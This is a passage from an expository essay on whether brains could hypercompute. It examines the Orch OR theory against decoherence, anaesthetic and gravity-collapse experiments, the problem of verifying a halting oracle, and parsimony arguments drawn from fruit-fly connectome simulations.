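If the first step fails, the measurement problem gives no reason to expect anything uncomputable, because a purely random collapse would solve it equally well. The proposal could still be true even if the argument for it is unsound.

### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose had no biological site for this process until the early 1990s, when he began to work with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist. Hameroff studied microtubules, hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres wide that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. They are made of a protein called tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. The two named their theory "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR. "Reduction" is another word for collapse, "objective" means that it happens without an observer, and "orchestrated" means that the brain organises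 it. The mechanism has five steps:

1. Signals from other neurons set the states of tubulins in a neuron's cell body and in its dendrites, the branches that receive signals.
2. Many tubulins enter a superposition of two states. The states differ mainly in their electrons, but the atomic nuclei also shift by a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), about the width of a nucleus.
3. The superposition spreads to other neurons and develops as a kind of quantum computation.
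4. The two arrangements of mass would curve spacetime in slightly different ways. Penrose holds that such a superposition is unstable and collapses into one arrangement after an average time of about *τ* ≈ *ħ*/*E*, where *E* is a gravitational energy that measures how much the arrangements differ.
5. The collapse is a moment of consciousness, and the tubulin states it selects influence whether the neurons fire.

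In standard quantum theory, the selection in the last step is random. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that it is neither random nor computable, but only when the superposition is isolated from its surroundings. If the surroundings take part in the collapse, their randomness masks any other influence. The claim therefore requires the microtubules to stay isolated until the superposition collapses.

### A collapse time in numbers

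Hameroff and Penrose estimate *E* by adding up the contributions of separate atomic nuclei. For a carbon nucleus of mass *m* and radius *a* that shifts by about its own width, the energy is roughly *Gm*²/*a*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. With *m* = 2.0 × 10^−26 kilograms and *a* = 2.5 × 10^−15 metres, this gives 1.1 × 10^−47 joules.

A tubulin weighs about as much as 9,200 carbon atoms, so it contributes about 10^−43 joules. Hameroff and Penrose consider 2 × 10^10 tubulins, which contribute about 2 × 10^−33 joules. Dividing *ħ*, about 10^−34 joule-seconds, by this energy gives a collapse time of about 50 milliseconds. Their figure is 25 milliseconds, which they chose to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. They describe their numbers as extremely rough, so the factor-of-two difference is unimportant. If one tubulin in a thousand took part, the superposition would extend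 over 20,000 neurons.

The collapse time is inversely proportional to the number of tubulins. By their figures, a billion tubulins would take half a second and a single tubulin about 16 years.

Critics ask how such a small energy could affect a protein, since it is about a trillion times smaller than the thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the energy only determines how long the superposition lasts and doesn't push anything. This answer is consistent, but it requires that nothing else disturb the superposition during that time.

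### Can microtubules stay in superposition long enough?

A superposition decoheres, or loses its quantum character, when its surroundings respond differently to its different states. An ion drifting past a charged object, for example, takes a different path depending on where the object is. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, those ions would be both inside and outside the cell. Tegmark (1999) calculated in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* that collisions would destroy this superposition in about 10^−20 seconds.

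For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance with about a thousand units of charge, in a superposition of two positions along the tube. The nearest ion destroys the superposition in a time of about

*τ* ≈ *a*³√(*mkT*) / (*Ngq*²*s*).

Here *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* its mass, *kT* the thermal energy, *N* the number of charges, *q* the size of each charge, *g* the Coulomb constant, and *s* the distance between the two positions. With *s* at least the width of a microtubule, the result is about 10^−13 seconds, far less than 25 milliseconds.

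Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. In Orch OR, *s* is the width of a nucleus, about ten million times smaller than Tegmark's value. They also replaced the charge with tubulin's weaker dipole field and allowed for the way water weakens electrical forces. They estimated that the superposition lasts 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, or 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds if a gel of the protein actin surrounds the microtubules and keeps the nearby water ordered. Only with the gel could it last long enough for a 25-millisecond collapse.

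They also objected that Tegmark's formula predicts faster decay of superpositions at lower temperatures, whereas experiments find the opposite. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) finds a mistake in this objection. It also faults Tegmark's calculation, but concludes that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence.

Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark analysed a different superposition. But their estimate uses the dipole moment of a single tubulin, whereas the theory requires 20 billion tubulins in one joint superposition, which an ion near any of them can disturb. If each tubulin has its own nearby ions, the equations behind Tegmark's formula imply that the superposition's lifetime is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins, which is about 140,000 for 20 billion. Even the longest estimate, which includes the effect of the gel, then falls below a millionth of a second.

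In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose suggested a way for the theory to work with a shorter coherence time. Two microtubule vibrations of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would produce a beat of 40 cycles a second, just as two musical notes of almost the same pitch produce a slow beat. Each collapse could then take only 10^−8 seconds. But a faster collapse requires more mass, and they estimate that it would involve about 10^18 tubulins in a billion neurons, or one per cent of the brain. By the same square-root rule, that many tubulins would lose coherence within 10^−10 seconds even in the gel, a hundred times too soon.

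These calculations could be wrong about conditions inside a cell, so direct measurements would be better evidence. Hameroff and Penrose rely on experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which found that single microtubules conduct electricity unusually well at certain frequencies. They treat a resonance at 10 kilohertz as evidence of coherence lasting 10^−4 seconds. However, a resonance frequency doesn't show how long a superposition lasts, since objects such as wine glasses resonate without being in a significant superposition.

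*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how far packets of energy called excitons travel through a microtubule. The average distance was 6.6 nanometres, and it fell to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and to 5.8 with isoflurane. This is evidence that microtubules have quantum effects of some kind and that anaesthetics weaken them. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin, and moving energy between neighbouring molecules is very different from holding the nuclei of billions of proteins in superposition.

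*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a March 2026 review, reports that long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature still lacks empirical support, and that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living animal. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025), written by proponents of the theory, acknowledges that nobody has proved that microtubules in different neurons become entangled, as the theory requires.

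### Do microtubules matter for consciousness?

Microtubules might have quantum effects that make no difference to consciousness. Most experiments that test for a link use anaesthetics, because these drugs remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's activity intact.

In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a drug that binds to microtubules makes rats harder to anaesthetise. Eight male rats breathed isoflurane in repeated sessions. The researchers turned each rat on its back and recorded when it could no longer right itself within 30 seconds, a standard sign of unconsciousness. After three to six sessions, they injected each rat with epothilone B, which stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. The people taking the measurements didn't know which injections contained the drug.

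After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats took longer. When the researchers left out eight outlying measurements, the difference remained statistically significant but the interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds.

The main weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came after those without it, so the rats may have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer in their late sessions than in their early ones. A comparison group that received only dummy injections on the same schedule would have given a clearer answer.

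Later studies make it more likely that the effect is real. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the same laboratory, reports that a study in mice confirmed that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from April 2026, also describes a broad replication with other microtubule drugs.

Even a secure result would not show whether quantum effects are involved. Microtubules carry materials to synapses and help regulate the strength of connections, so a drug that binds to them could alter the response to an anaesthetic by ordinary chemical means. *Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes a better test, which is to measure quantum signals in microtubules while applying several anaesthetics at several doses. If Orch OR is right, higher doses should weaken the signals more, and the drugs that weaken them most should be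 the most potent anaesthetics. So far, only computer models have shown such a match.

### Does gravity collapse quantum states?

Orch OR also depends on a claim about physics that has nothing to do with brains. The physicist Lajos Diósi proposed the same formula for the collapse time before Penrose did. The formula requires the further assumption that each particle's mass is spread over some width *R*₀, because if the mass were concentrated at a point, the gravitational energy would be infinite and every superposition would collapse at once. Diósi treats *R*₀ as an unknown constant, while Penrose uses the quantum spread of nuclei in the material.

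Diósi also proposed a law of motion in which collapses happen at random. These collapses would constantly jostle all particles, causing charged ones to give off radiation. Researchers can look for this radiation without creating a large superposition.

*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Diósi's law in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy where the rock blocks almost all cosmic rays. A shielded germanium detector ran for about 62 days and recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range, compared with 506 expected from known radioactivity. Diósi's law predicts 1.8 × 10^−29/*R*₀³ additional events, with *R*₀ in metres. For Penrose's choice of *R*₀, about 5 × 10^−12 metres in cold germanium, it predicts about 144,000. The experiment therefore rules out Diósi's law combined with Penrose's value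 of *R*₀. If Diósi's law is correct, *R*₀ is greater than 5.4 × 10^−11 metres with 95 per cent probability.

Diósi's model survives this result if *R*₀ is large enough, as Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi and others from the original team, explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026). Accounts that describe the model as refuted, such as *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), therefore overstate the result. XENONnT, a dark matter detector, has since raised the minimum *R*₀ to 4.5 × 10^−10 metres. Penrose's formula for the collapse time remains untested, because he never supplied a law of motion and so predicts no radiation.

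If Diósi's law were correct, the new limit would invalidate the Orch OR calculation. Hameroff and Penrose treat the mass of each carbon atom as concentrated within 2.5 × 10^−15 metres, about 180,000 times less than the new minimum of 4.5 × 10^−10 metres. At that minimum width, the masses of neighbouring nuclei overlap and a protein acts like smooth matter. For this case, Hagan and colleagues give an energy of about *GM*²*s*²/(2*r*³) for a sphere of mass *M* and radius *r* that shifts by a small distance *s*. Applied to the two halves of each tubulin, with a radius of about 2.5 nanometres and the same shift as before, the formula implies that 20 billion tubulins would take hundreds of thousands of years to collapse.

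Orch OR can avoid this result by rejecting Diósi's law, but it then has no law describing how collapse happens. A direct test would put a fairly heavy object in a superposition of different positions and check whether it collapses in the predicted time. Donadi and colleagues calculate that a mirror of 10^−12 kilograms should take between 2 and 13 milliseconds to collapse. The large molecules that physicists had put in such superpositions by 2021 were about a hundred billion times lighter.

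### Which function would the collapse compute?

None of these experiments tests whether a collapse can do something no program can. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) defends a quantum theory of consciousness but points out that one can drop the claims about non-computability and gravity and keep the rest. It says the non-computability claim may be justified because human reasoning is very hard to model with classical neural networks, but a process can be hard to model and still be computable.

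Success in the physical experiments wouldn't show that neurons contain a non-computable step either. The formula for the collapse time contains only masses, positions and constants of nature, so a program can calculate it. In Diósi's version the outcomes are random, with probabilities that a program can also calculate if the constants are computable. A Turing machine with random bits could then match a brain in which such collapses occur. Penrose's claim also requires a law that determines which outcome occurs and that no program can follow.

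Nobody has stated this law. Hameroff and Penrose refer only to "some non-computational new physics" and don't name a function that the collapse would compute. *Consciousness, the brain, and space-time geometry*, also by proponents of the theory, asserts that collapse introduces non-computability and that this distinguishes minds from classical computers. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review from July 2026, still describes the theory in similar terms.

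In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose described an imaginary universe whose next state depends on whether copies of certain shapes can tile an infinite plane, which no program can decide for every set of shapes. But he didn't offer this universe's rule as a law of collapse. The book also mentions that quantum gravity might involve deciding whether two four-dimensional spaces have the same topology, another uncomputable problem. This idea comes closest to a candidate for such a law, but it doesn't explain how a collapse in a microtubule would produce the answers.

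The argument from Gödel's theorem, which led to the theory, would also count against any particular function that Orch OR might name, if the argument worked. If collapses in the brain solved the halting problem, Penrose's reasoning would still apply to the brain as it does to ordinary machines, because a machine with a halting oracle can't decide its own halting problem. The reasoning would then imply that mathematicians can see truths that such a brain can't establish. The same is true of every stronger oracle, as Penrose recognised.

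A collapse can give a right answer only if a function defines one. An uncomputable pattern in its outcomes would refute the bold physical thesis but would not help a mathematician. For a brain to hypercompute, a question about a program would have to reach the microtubules in coded form, and the collapse would have to select the state that represents the correct answer. Orch OR describes how synapses might set the states of tubulins and how those states might affect firing, but it does not explain why the collapse would select the correct state.

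## Could an observation show that a brain or device hypercomputes?

In 1958, Martin Davis asked how we could ever exclude the possibility that extraterrestrial visitors might present us with a device that solves the halting problem. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, ask how we would recognise one. They point out that anyone who knows an ordinary computer's program can, in principle, prove what it does for every input. With a device of unknown design, the only evidence is its answers and how long each one takes. Much the same is true of brains, because nobody knows what program, if any, a brain follows.

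### What a test can catch

An examiner gives the box a program, notes the answer and then runs the program on an ordinary computer.

| The box's answer | The truth | What the examiner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | It halts | Running the program eventually confirms the answer |
| "Never halts" | It halts | Running the program eventually refutes the answer |
| "Never halts" | It never halts | No run confirms the answer, though a proof sometimes can |
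| "Halts" | It never halts | No run refutes the answer, though a proof sometimes can |

The last row causes the most trouble. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. The claim "this box is a halting oracle" is not falsifiable for an examiner who has only a computer and the box, because no method exposes every wrong "halts" answer.

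To see why, suppose that a testing program rejected every false box after finitely many questions and never rejected a true one. We could then use it, without any box, to establish that a program *p* never halts. We would run the tester on every possible pattern of answers that includes "*p* halts" and wait for it to reject them all. If *p* never halts, all these patterns are false, so the tester eventually rejects each one. Each question has two possible answers, so the patterns form a tree that splits in two at each question. By König's lemma, such a tree is finite if all its branches end, so the search finishes. If *p* does halt, a true oracle's answers are among the patterns, and the search never finishes. Running *p* alongside the search would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

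### Asking for the number of steps

Jessica Taylor proposed fixing this by asking the box for more information. A constructive halting oracle answers either "never halts" or with a whole number *n*, which means that the program halts within *n* steps. The claim that a box is such an oracle is falsifiable, because both kinds of error can be detected. If the box says "never halts" about a program that halts, running the program reveals the mistake. If the box gives a number *n* for a program that never halts, running the program for *n* steps shows that it hasn't halted by then. A constructive oracle doesn't require more computing power than a plain one, because anyone with a plain halting oracle could find *n* by running the programs that halt and counting their steps.

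Taylor proved that the same repair works at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The question of whether *p* halts on every input, for example, is one level above the halting problem. If a constructive oracle answers "yes", it must also give, for any input *x* the examiner chooses, a number of steps within which *p* halts on *x*. If it answers "no", it must name an input on which *p* never halts.

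If "yes" is wrong, *p* runs forever on some input. When the examiner tries that input, *p* is still running after the number of steps the oracle gives. If "no" is wrong, *p* eventually halts on the input the oracle named.

At higher levels, the examiner and the oracle take more turns naming numbers, as in a game, and the oracle's choices may depend only on the moves so far. The game ends in a claim about particular numbers that a computer can check, and an oracle that defends a false statement can always lose. The examiner needn't know the winning moves in advance, because a search through all finite sequences of numbers will reach them. Taylor concluded that anyone who accepts falsifiable claims as meaningful should accept that it is meaningful to call a box a hypercomputer.

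### Answers that arrive one digit at a time

Vanessa Kosoy objected that Taylor's repair assumes an observer can receive any whole number, however large, in a single observation. Real observers take in finitely many bits at a time, so a large number has to arrive digit by digit. A false oracle could output "halts" for a program that never halts and then keep printing digits forever. The examiner can't set a deadline, because a genuine oracle might need longer than any deadline allows. The search for busy beavers has shown that even a six-state machine can halt after a number of steps too large for anyone to write out.

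Such a fraud can be consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so one can add the axiom "a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic eventually halts" without creating a contradiction. Some structure, called a nonstandard model, then satisfies all the axioms. It contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number, and in it the search halts after one of these extra numbers of steps. An oracle that described this model would say that the search halts. If the examiner asked whether it took more than a million steps, or a trillion, or any other ordinary whole number, the oracle could answer "yes" each time without contradicting the axioms.

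Kosoy's general claim is that if a computable procedure can test a complete hypothesis about the environment, even if only in the long run, then the hypothesis describes a computable environment. A complete hypothesis makes one definite prediction for every observation. The philosophers Kelly and Schulte had already proved a similar result for observations with finitely many possible outcomes in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (1995). Their proof turns the test into a program that calculates the predictions.

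Suppose that a box prints 0s and 1s, and that a tester announces "accept" or "reject" after each digit. The tester may change its verdict as often as it likes. If the hypothesis is true, it must accept at every stage from some point on, say from the thousandth digit. If the hypothesis is false, it must not settle on "accept". A program can then work out the predicted digits without the box:

1. List all strings of 0s and 1s of some length above a thousand.
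2. Cross out every string on which the tester would have announced "reject" at any stage from the thousandth digit on.
3. Repeat with longer and longer strings. Every wrong opening eventually has all its continuations crossed out. Otherwise, by König's lemma, some endless wrong sequence would make the tester accept forever.
4. When only one opening of the desired length remains, print it. It is the predicted one.

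Leshem (2006), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, proves a similar theorem and concludes that anyone who accepts uncomputable physics must revise Popper's account of how experiments refute theories.

Kelly and Schulte also show why Taylor's proof worked. If an observation can have infinitely many outcomes, a computer can sometimes refute a complete hypothesis whose predictions no program can calculate. A constructive oracle's answer can be any whole number, so this case covers it if the number arrives all at once. Taylor conceded Kosoy's point and noted that the argument assumes an oracle that returns an ordinary whole number. People read finitely many symbols at a time, so the finite case applies to them.

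The theorem doesn't rule out incomplete hypotheses, which don't specify every observation. One of Kosoy's examples is "this box is a halting oracle in some model of Peano arithmetic". A simpler example is that the box always answers within a minute and, for every program that stops, correctly says whether it prints 0. The box may give any answer about programs that never stop. An examiner can refute this hypothesis by running programs and comparing their output with the box's answers, but no box that merely runs a program can satisfy it.

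The reason is a variant of Turing's argument. Suppose the box runs a program *b*. Let *d* be a program that runs *b* to check whether *d* itself prints 0. If *b* outputs "yes", *d* prints 1, and if *b* outputs "no", *d* prints 0. In both cases *d* then stops. The box is therefore wrong about *d*, and anyone who runs *d* can see this. An examiner who doesn't know *b* can't write *d* down, but will eventually reach it by trying every program.

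The program *d* makes it possible to show by experiment that a box with a hidden algorithm fails to solve the halting problem, contrary to what Vorobey (1998) argued in *Church-Turing hypothesis*. A box that never failed this test would be a hypercomputer, although nobody could tell which uncomputable function it computed. But no finite number of successes shows that a box will never fail, because some longer program would give all the same answers and make its first mistake later.

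### The 2004 exchange on finite verification

Contributors to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list debated in 2004 whether this lack of final confirmation counts against hypercomputers in particular. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2004) discussed the logician Dana Scott's argument, quoted by Davis, that no finite set of measurements can verify that a machine solves the halting problem. Chow liked the argument but worried that it might also imply that nobody can know a calculator multiplies, since nobody can check it on every pair of numbers. He wanted a principle that would count against hypercomputers but not ordinary computers, and suggested that a computation deserves a special kind of certainty if people can check it with finite time and energy.

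Ord (2004), in *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, saw no new problem, because infinitely many functions always fit our finite data. Ord thought we should accept a machine's answers if our physics led us to believe that it solved the halting problem. In another message, Ord asked whether Chow would still refuse to accept the answers if the most powerful classical computers had checked them for a thousand years without finding an error, and a physical theory that had been stable for just as long explained how the machine worked.

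Shortly before Ord wrote, in February 2004, Chow described an imaginary experiment to another contributor, Joe Shipman. A physical theory predicts that the result will be 1 if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. If the result is 1, ZFC may be consistent, or it may be inconsistent and the experiment has refuted the theory. By contrast, people can check a proof found by computer without relying on the theory of how the computer works.

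Later that month, Chow added that we should trust a theory only within the range where we can test it. If Newtonian mechanics works at 10, 100 and 1,000 metres per second, we can rely on it at 500 but not at arbitrarily high speeds. Chow granted that ordinary computers also run under untested conditions, but these mostly lie between conditions we have tested, and we could test them too. A halting oracle must take account of an endless run, which nobody can observe.

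Ord is right that finite data never single out one function, computable or not. But the theorems of Kelly and Schulte and of Leshem provide much of the distinction that Chow wanted. A single testing program can eventually expose any faulty multiplication machine while continuing to accept a correct one, but no such program exists for the halting problem. It can still be rational to trust an oracle because of a good physical theory, but that trust depends more on the theory than trust in a calculator does, since anyone can check a calculator's answers one by one.

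Koskensilta (2004), writing on the same list, described a case in which such trust would be reasonable. A well-confirmed theory predicts that a device can decide whether statements of the form "every number has property *P*" are true, where a computer can check *P* for any given number. If a statement is false, the device also gives a counterexample. People test the device on statements they have already settled, then on open ones, until it produces a new counterexample that a computer confirms. Koskensilta thought that doubting the device would then be no more sensible than doubting quantum physics. However, this success would directly confirm only the answers that come with counterexamples, and trust in the answer "true" would still depend on the theory.

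The logician Harvey Friedman tried to avoid infinity by imagining aliens whose device handles only Turing machines with about a hundred rules. In *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, Davis (2004) observed that a Turing machine of this size could search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and asked whether anyone would accept the device's answer "doesn't halt" as a proof of the conjecture. Friedman replied that suitable experiments on the device would make its answer more convincing than anything we know in science outside mathematics, though less convincing than a proof. Chow didn't directly disagree, but noted that we already have this kind of evidence for many mathematical statements. For example, passing many randomised tests is evidence that a number is prime.

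Limiting the size of the questions creates another difficulty. Chow pointed out that a trivial machine that always gives the same answer can be right about any single halting question, so one correct answer, even to a famous problem, is poor evidence of hypercomputation.

In *On Hypercomputation*, Taranovsky (2004) thought people could verify a device with a size limit but not a full halting oracle. In a later message, Taranovsky described what convincing evidence might look like: a physical theory would make many apparently unrelated predictions, experiments would confirm them, and the results would coherently settle outstanding mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis. If the device reported a contradiction in some system of axioms, people could usually extract a proof of the contradiction. Chow replied that ordinary computation could do all this too, and that computers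 searching for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis already seemed to settle that question in the right way.

### Testing a person

Syropoulos (2004) mentioned Selmer Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen's view that human minds are already hypercomputers, and remarked that many expert programmers can tell whether a "simple" program will loop forever. But software can do this too, and programs that do it helped to settle the five-state busy beaver problem, so evidence of hypercomputation would have to come from much harder programs.

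Leitsch and colleagues suggest asking the subject which programs in a finite set halt. The set would include some that halt and some that don't, and the examiners would already have the answers, preferably with proofs. A single wrong answer would refute a claim of infallibility. If every answer were right, and the time taken didn't depend on how complicated the proofs were, the subject would be behaving differently from a program that searches for proofs. They stress that this wouldn't verify hypercomputation. A subject that had memorised the answers would also take constant time, so the examiners would have to keep the programs secret until the test.

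They could write such programs by starting from one whose behaviour they know and disguising it. A test on a person would also need controls against more ordinary explanations:

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The examiners pick programs at random from a large collection | A selection that suits the subject |
| Half the programs halt, and both halves look alike in length and style | Guessing from appearances |
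| The subject works alone, without a computer, and nobody in the room knows the answers | Outside help and unintended hints |
| Some programs return weeks later in a new disguise | Memorised or inconsistent answers |
| The best available software gets the same programs and the same time | Skill that a computer can match |

Someone guessing on a hundred such programs would get seventy or more right only about once in 25,000 attempts. But beating chance would show only that the person had some skill. Comparing the person with the software matters more, and the software has to be up to date, because a performance that no program could match in 2004 may be routine now.

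For some hard problems, an examiner can check answers without knowing them in advance. Suppose someone claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The examiner secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points and asks which network it was. If the structures were the same, the person could only guess, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. Leitsch and colleagues explain that similar question-and-answer methods exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, a class that does not include the halting problem.

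A perfect score on a test with known answers wouldn't show that the person knew anything beyond the reach of a Turing machine, because a machine that lists proofs would eventually find any proof the examiners have. The examiners could also ask about programs that nobody has yet settled, seal the person's answers and wait for mathematicians to catch up. This would rule out leaks and memorised answers, but the machine would eventually find any proof the mathematicians found too.

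The strongest evidence would be success that continued, at the same speed, as the programs grew longer. A box that runs a program *b* makes a mistake about the program *d*, which need only be slightly longer than *b*. A box running a short program would therefore make a mistake about some fairly short program, but a brain could be running a very long one. If a program that imitates the brain is 10^15 binary digits long, Turing's upper estimate of the brain's storage, the argument guarantees a mistake only on some program of roughly that length. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about three million years to read it. A lifetime of correct answers would therefore be compatible with a Turing-equivalent brain, though it would be a good reason to look for an unknown process in that brain.

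Unexplained skill is much weaker evidence of hypercomputation. Vorobey imagines giving a modern computer, sealed in a box, to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Cauchy could not have explained how it solved hard problems, but it would only have been running a program. Similarly, when mathematicians can't say how they arrived at an idea, their brains could still have been running a program.

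No human performance so far comes close to passing such a test. Even Antihydra, with only six states, was still unsettled in mid-2025.

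## Why is a Turing-equivalent brain or universe called simpler?

No test has yet distinguished a Turing-equivalent brain from one that hypercomputes, so people who favour Turing-equivalence often appeal to parsimony, the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well. But "simpler" can mean several things. A theory has simple laws if its basic rules are few and short. It has a simple ontology if it assumes few kinds of things exist. It has a short program if a few lines of code can generate everything it describes. A theory can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a very short program can run every other program in turn, and so generate far more than any one of them.

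### Nothing beyond the known mechanisms

The most common argument is that hypercomputation adds something to the brain without explaining anything more. Neuroscientists explain what neurons do in terms of ion channels, membrane voltages and chemical transmitters, and programs can simulate all of these using the standard equations. A hypercomputing brain would need an additional mechanism, and no known fact about behaviour requires one.

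Simulations of whole nervous systems show how far ordinary mechanisms go. Biologists have mapped the connectome of the fruit fly, meaning all its neurons and the synapses between them. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned such a map into a program with about 127,000 model neurons. Each neuron has a voltage *v* above its resting level and an input *g*, both in millivolts, which change with time in milliseconds as follows:

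20 d*v*/d*t* = *g* − *v*  and  5 d*g*/d*t* = −*g*.

When a neuron fires, each of its synapses adds 0.275 to the *g* of the receiving neuron, or subtracts 0.275 if the firing neuron is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its *v* exceeds 7, and its voltage then returns to rest. By these equations, a single impulse can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses. Shiu and colleagues took every number from earlier work except the 0.275, which they chose.

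They tested the model mainly on feeding. When they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube fired every time. After they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. Of the 11 types that the model predicted would lift the tube, ten did, and so did four of the 95 that it predicted would not. The model was right about 95 per cent of the types, though always predicting "no" would have been right about 87 per cent. Better evidence came from a class of taste neurons that researchers had thought attracted flies. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, and experiments confirmed this. Overall, 91 per cent of 164 tested predictions agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent without the 106-type screen.

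A larger model adds the nerve cord, which controls the legs. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons using the earlier model's settings, without any training, and connected the network to a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies each explored nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, and reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections between neurons but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, the flies reached 18 per cent.

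Hand-written rules supplied the walking movements and calculated which side the odour was stronger on. The network determined only whether the fly turned towards or away from the odour, and how strongly. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and only seven passed outright. In the network, odours activated 68 per cent of the cells in a region that handles smell, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in real flies.

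Where the models failed, every repair or suspected cause was an ordinary mechanism that a program can include. The simulated neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to drive the next neuron in the chain, because real flies also have an electrical connection there that the map leaves out. When Minnick and colleagues added one by hand, the pathway worked. Weakening one class of synapses to 15 per cent of its strength brought the response to odours into a realistic range. Shiu and colleagues found their model's errors mostly in inhibitory neurons, which can have no effect in a model where nothing fires without input, and in a neuron that probably releases slow-acting chemicals.

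These simulations are evidence for Turing-equivalence, although the objection that they could never have counted against it is partly right. A simulation is a program, so whatever it reproduces is computable, and researchers can respond to any mismatch by writing a better program. But a compact program that correctly predicts responses nobody has yet measured is much better evidence than a table of past behaviour, and a long run of mismatches that no ordinary mechanism could repair would have been a reason to suspect something else. A more serious limitation is that the results are about feeding in flies, so someone who agrees with Penrose can accept all of them and still hold that mathematical understanding needs an uncomputable process.

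Some popular demonstrations deserve less weight. The company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a preprint showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could control a simulated fly's body. Minnick and colleagues explain that the worm network worked through a decoder that researchers had trained to imitate real flies, and that such a trained decoder can let a network with any wiring drive a body. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined online videos of fly brains playing computer games and found that most of those with available code do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The two research models are better evidence because they were compared with shuffled wiring.

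### Who has to prove what?

In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland denies that Turing-equivalence deserves to be the default. He thinks the brain might be a computer that can compute more than a Turing machine can, or it might not compute at all and still behave in ways that only such a computer could simulate. Which of these is true, if either, is an empirical question that nothing known in the 1990s had settled.

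Copeland finds the opposite assumption hidden in well-known arguments. The computer scientist Allen Newell argued in 1980 that a properly instructed universal machine can become any other system, and therefore a generally intelligent one. This follows only if intelligent systems do not rely on uncomputable functions, which Newell did not show. Copeland notes that John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, two prominent critics of artificial intelligence, made the same assumption. Copeland also thinks the assumption has kept scientists from exploring uncomputable models of the mind. If so, the lack of successful models of that kind is only weak evidence against them.

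That complaint was stronger when Copeland made it. Researchers have since studied analog networks, quantum proposals and relativistic computers in detail, and none of this work has explained a measurement of the brain that computable models cannot. But Copeland is right that "the brain is Turing-equivalent" is a substantial claim about nature and needs evidence like any other. Adopting it as a working hypothesis requires less evidence, because scientists can build computable models, see where they fail and abandon the hypothesis if the failures warrant it.

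Copeland also doubts that noise guarantees a computable model. Suppose that for every level of noise, some program imitates a neuron as accurately as the noise allows. There may be no method for finding the right program each time the noise falls, just as there is no method for finding the next digit of an uncomputable number. Then no single program would work at every level. The reasoning is valid, but it matters only if the noise can fall without limit. A living human brain stays near 37 °C, so its thermal noise never drops below a certain level. A program accurate enough for the lowest noise level could also imitate the neuron at higher levels by adding random noise.

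Some people expect nature to exceed Turing machines. Teuscher and Sipper quote Copeland as writing that it would be, or should be, "one of the great astonishments of science" if nature never did so. One argument for this expectation is weak because it treats the laws of nature as a random sample of functions, almost all of which are uncomputable. The known laws of physics do not look like such a sample. They are mostly smooth and fit on a page, while almost all functions are discontinuous at every point and have no definition that anyone could write down.

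### Convergence at the Turing level

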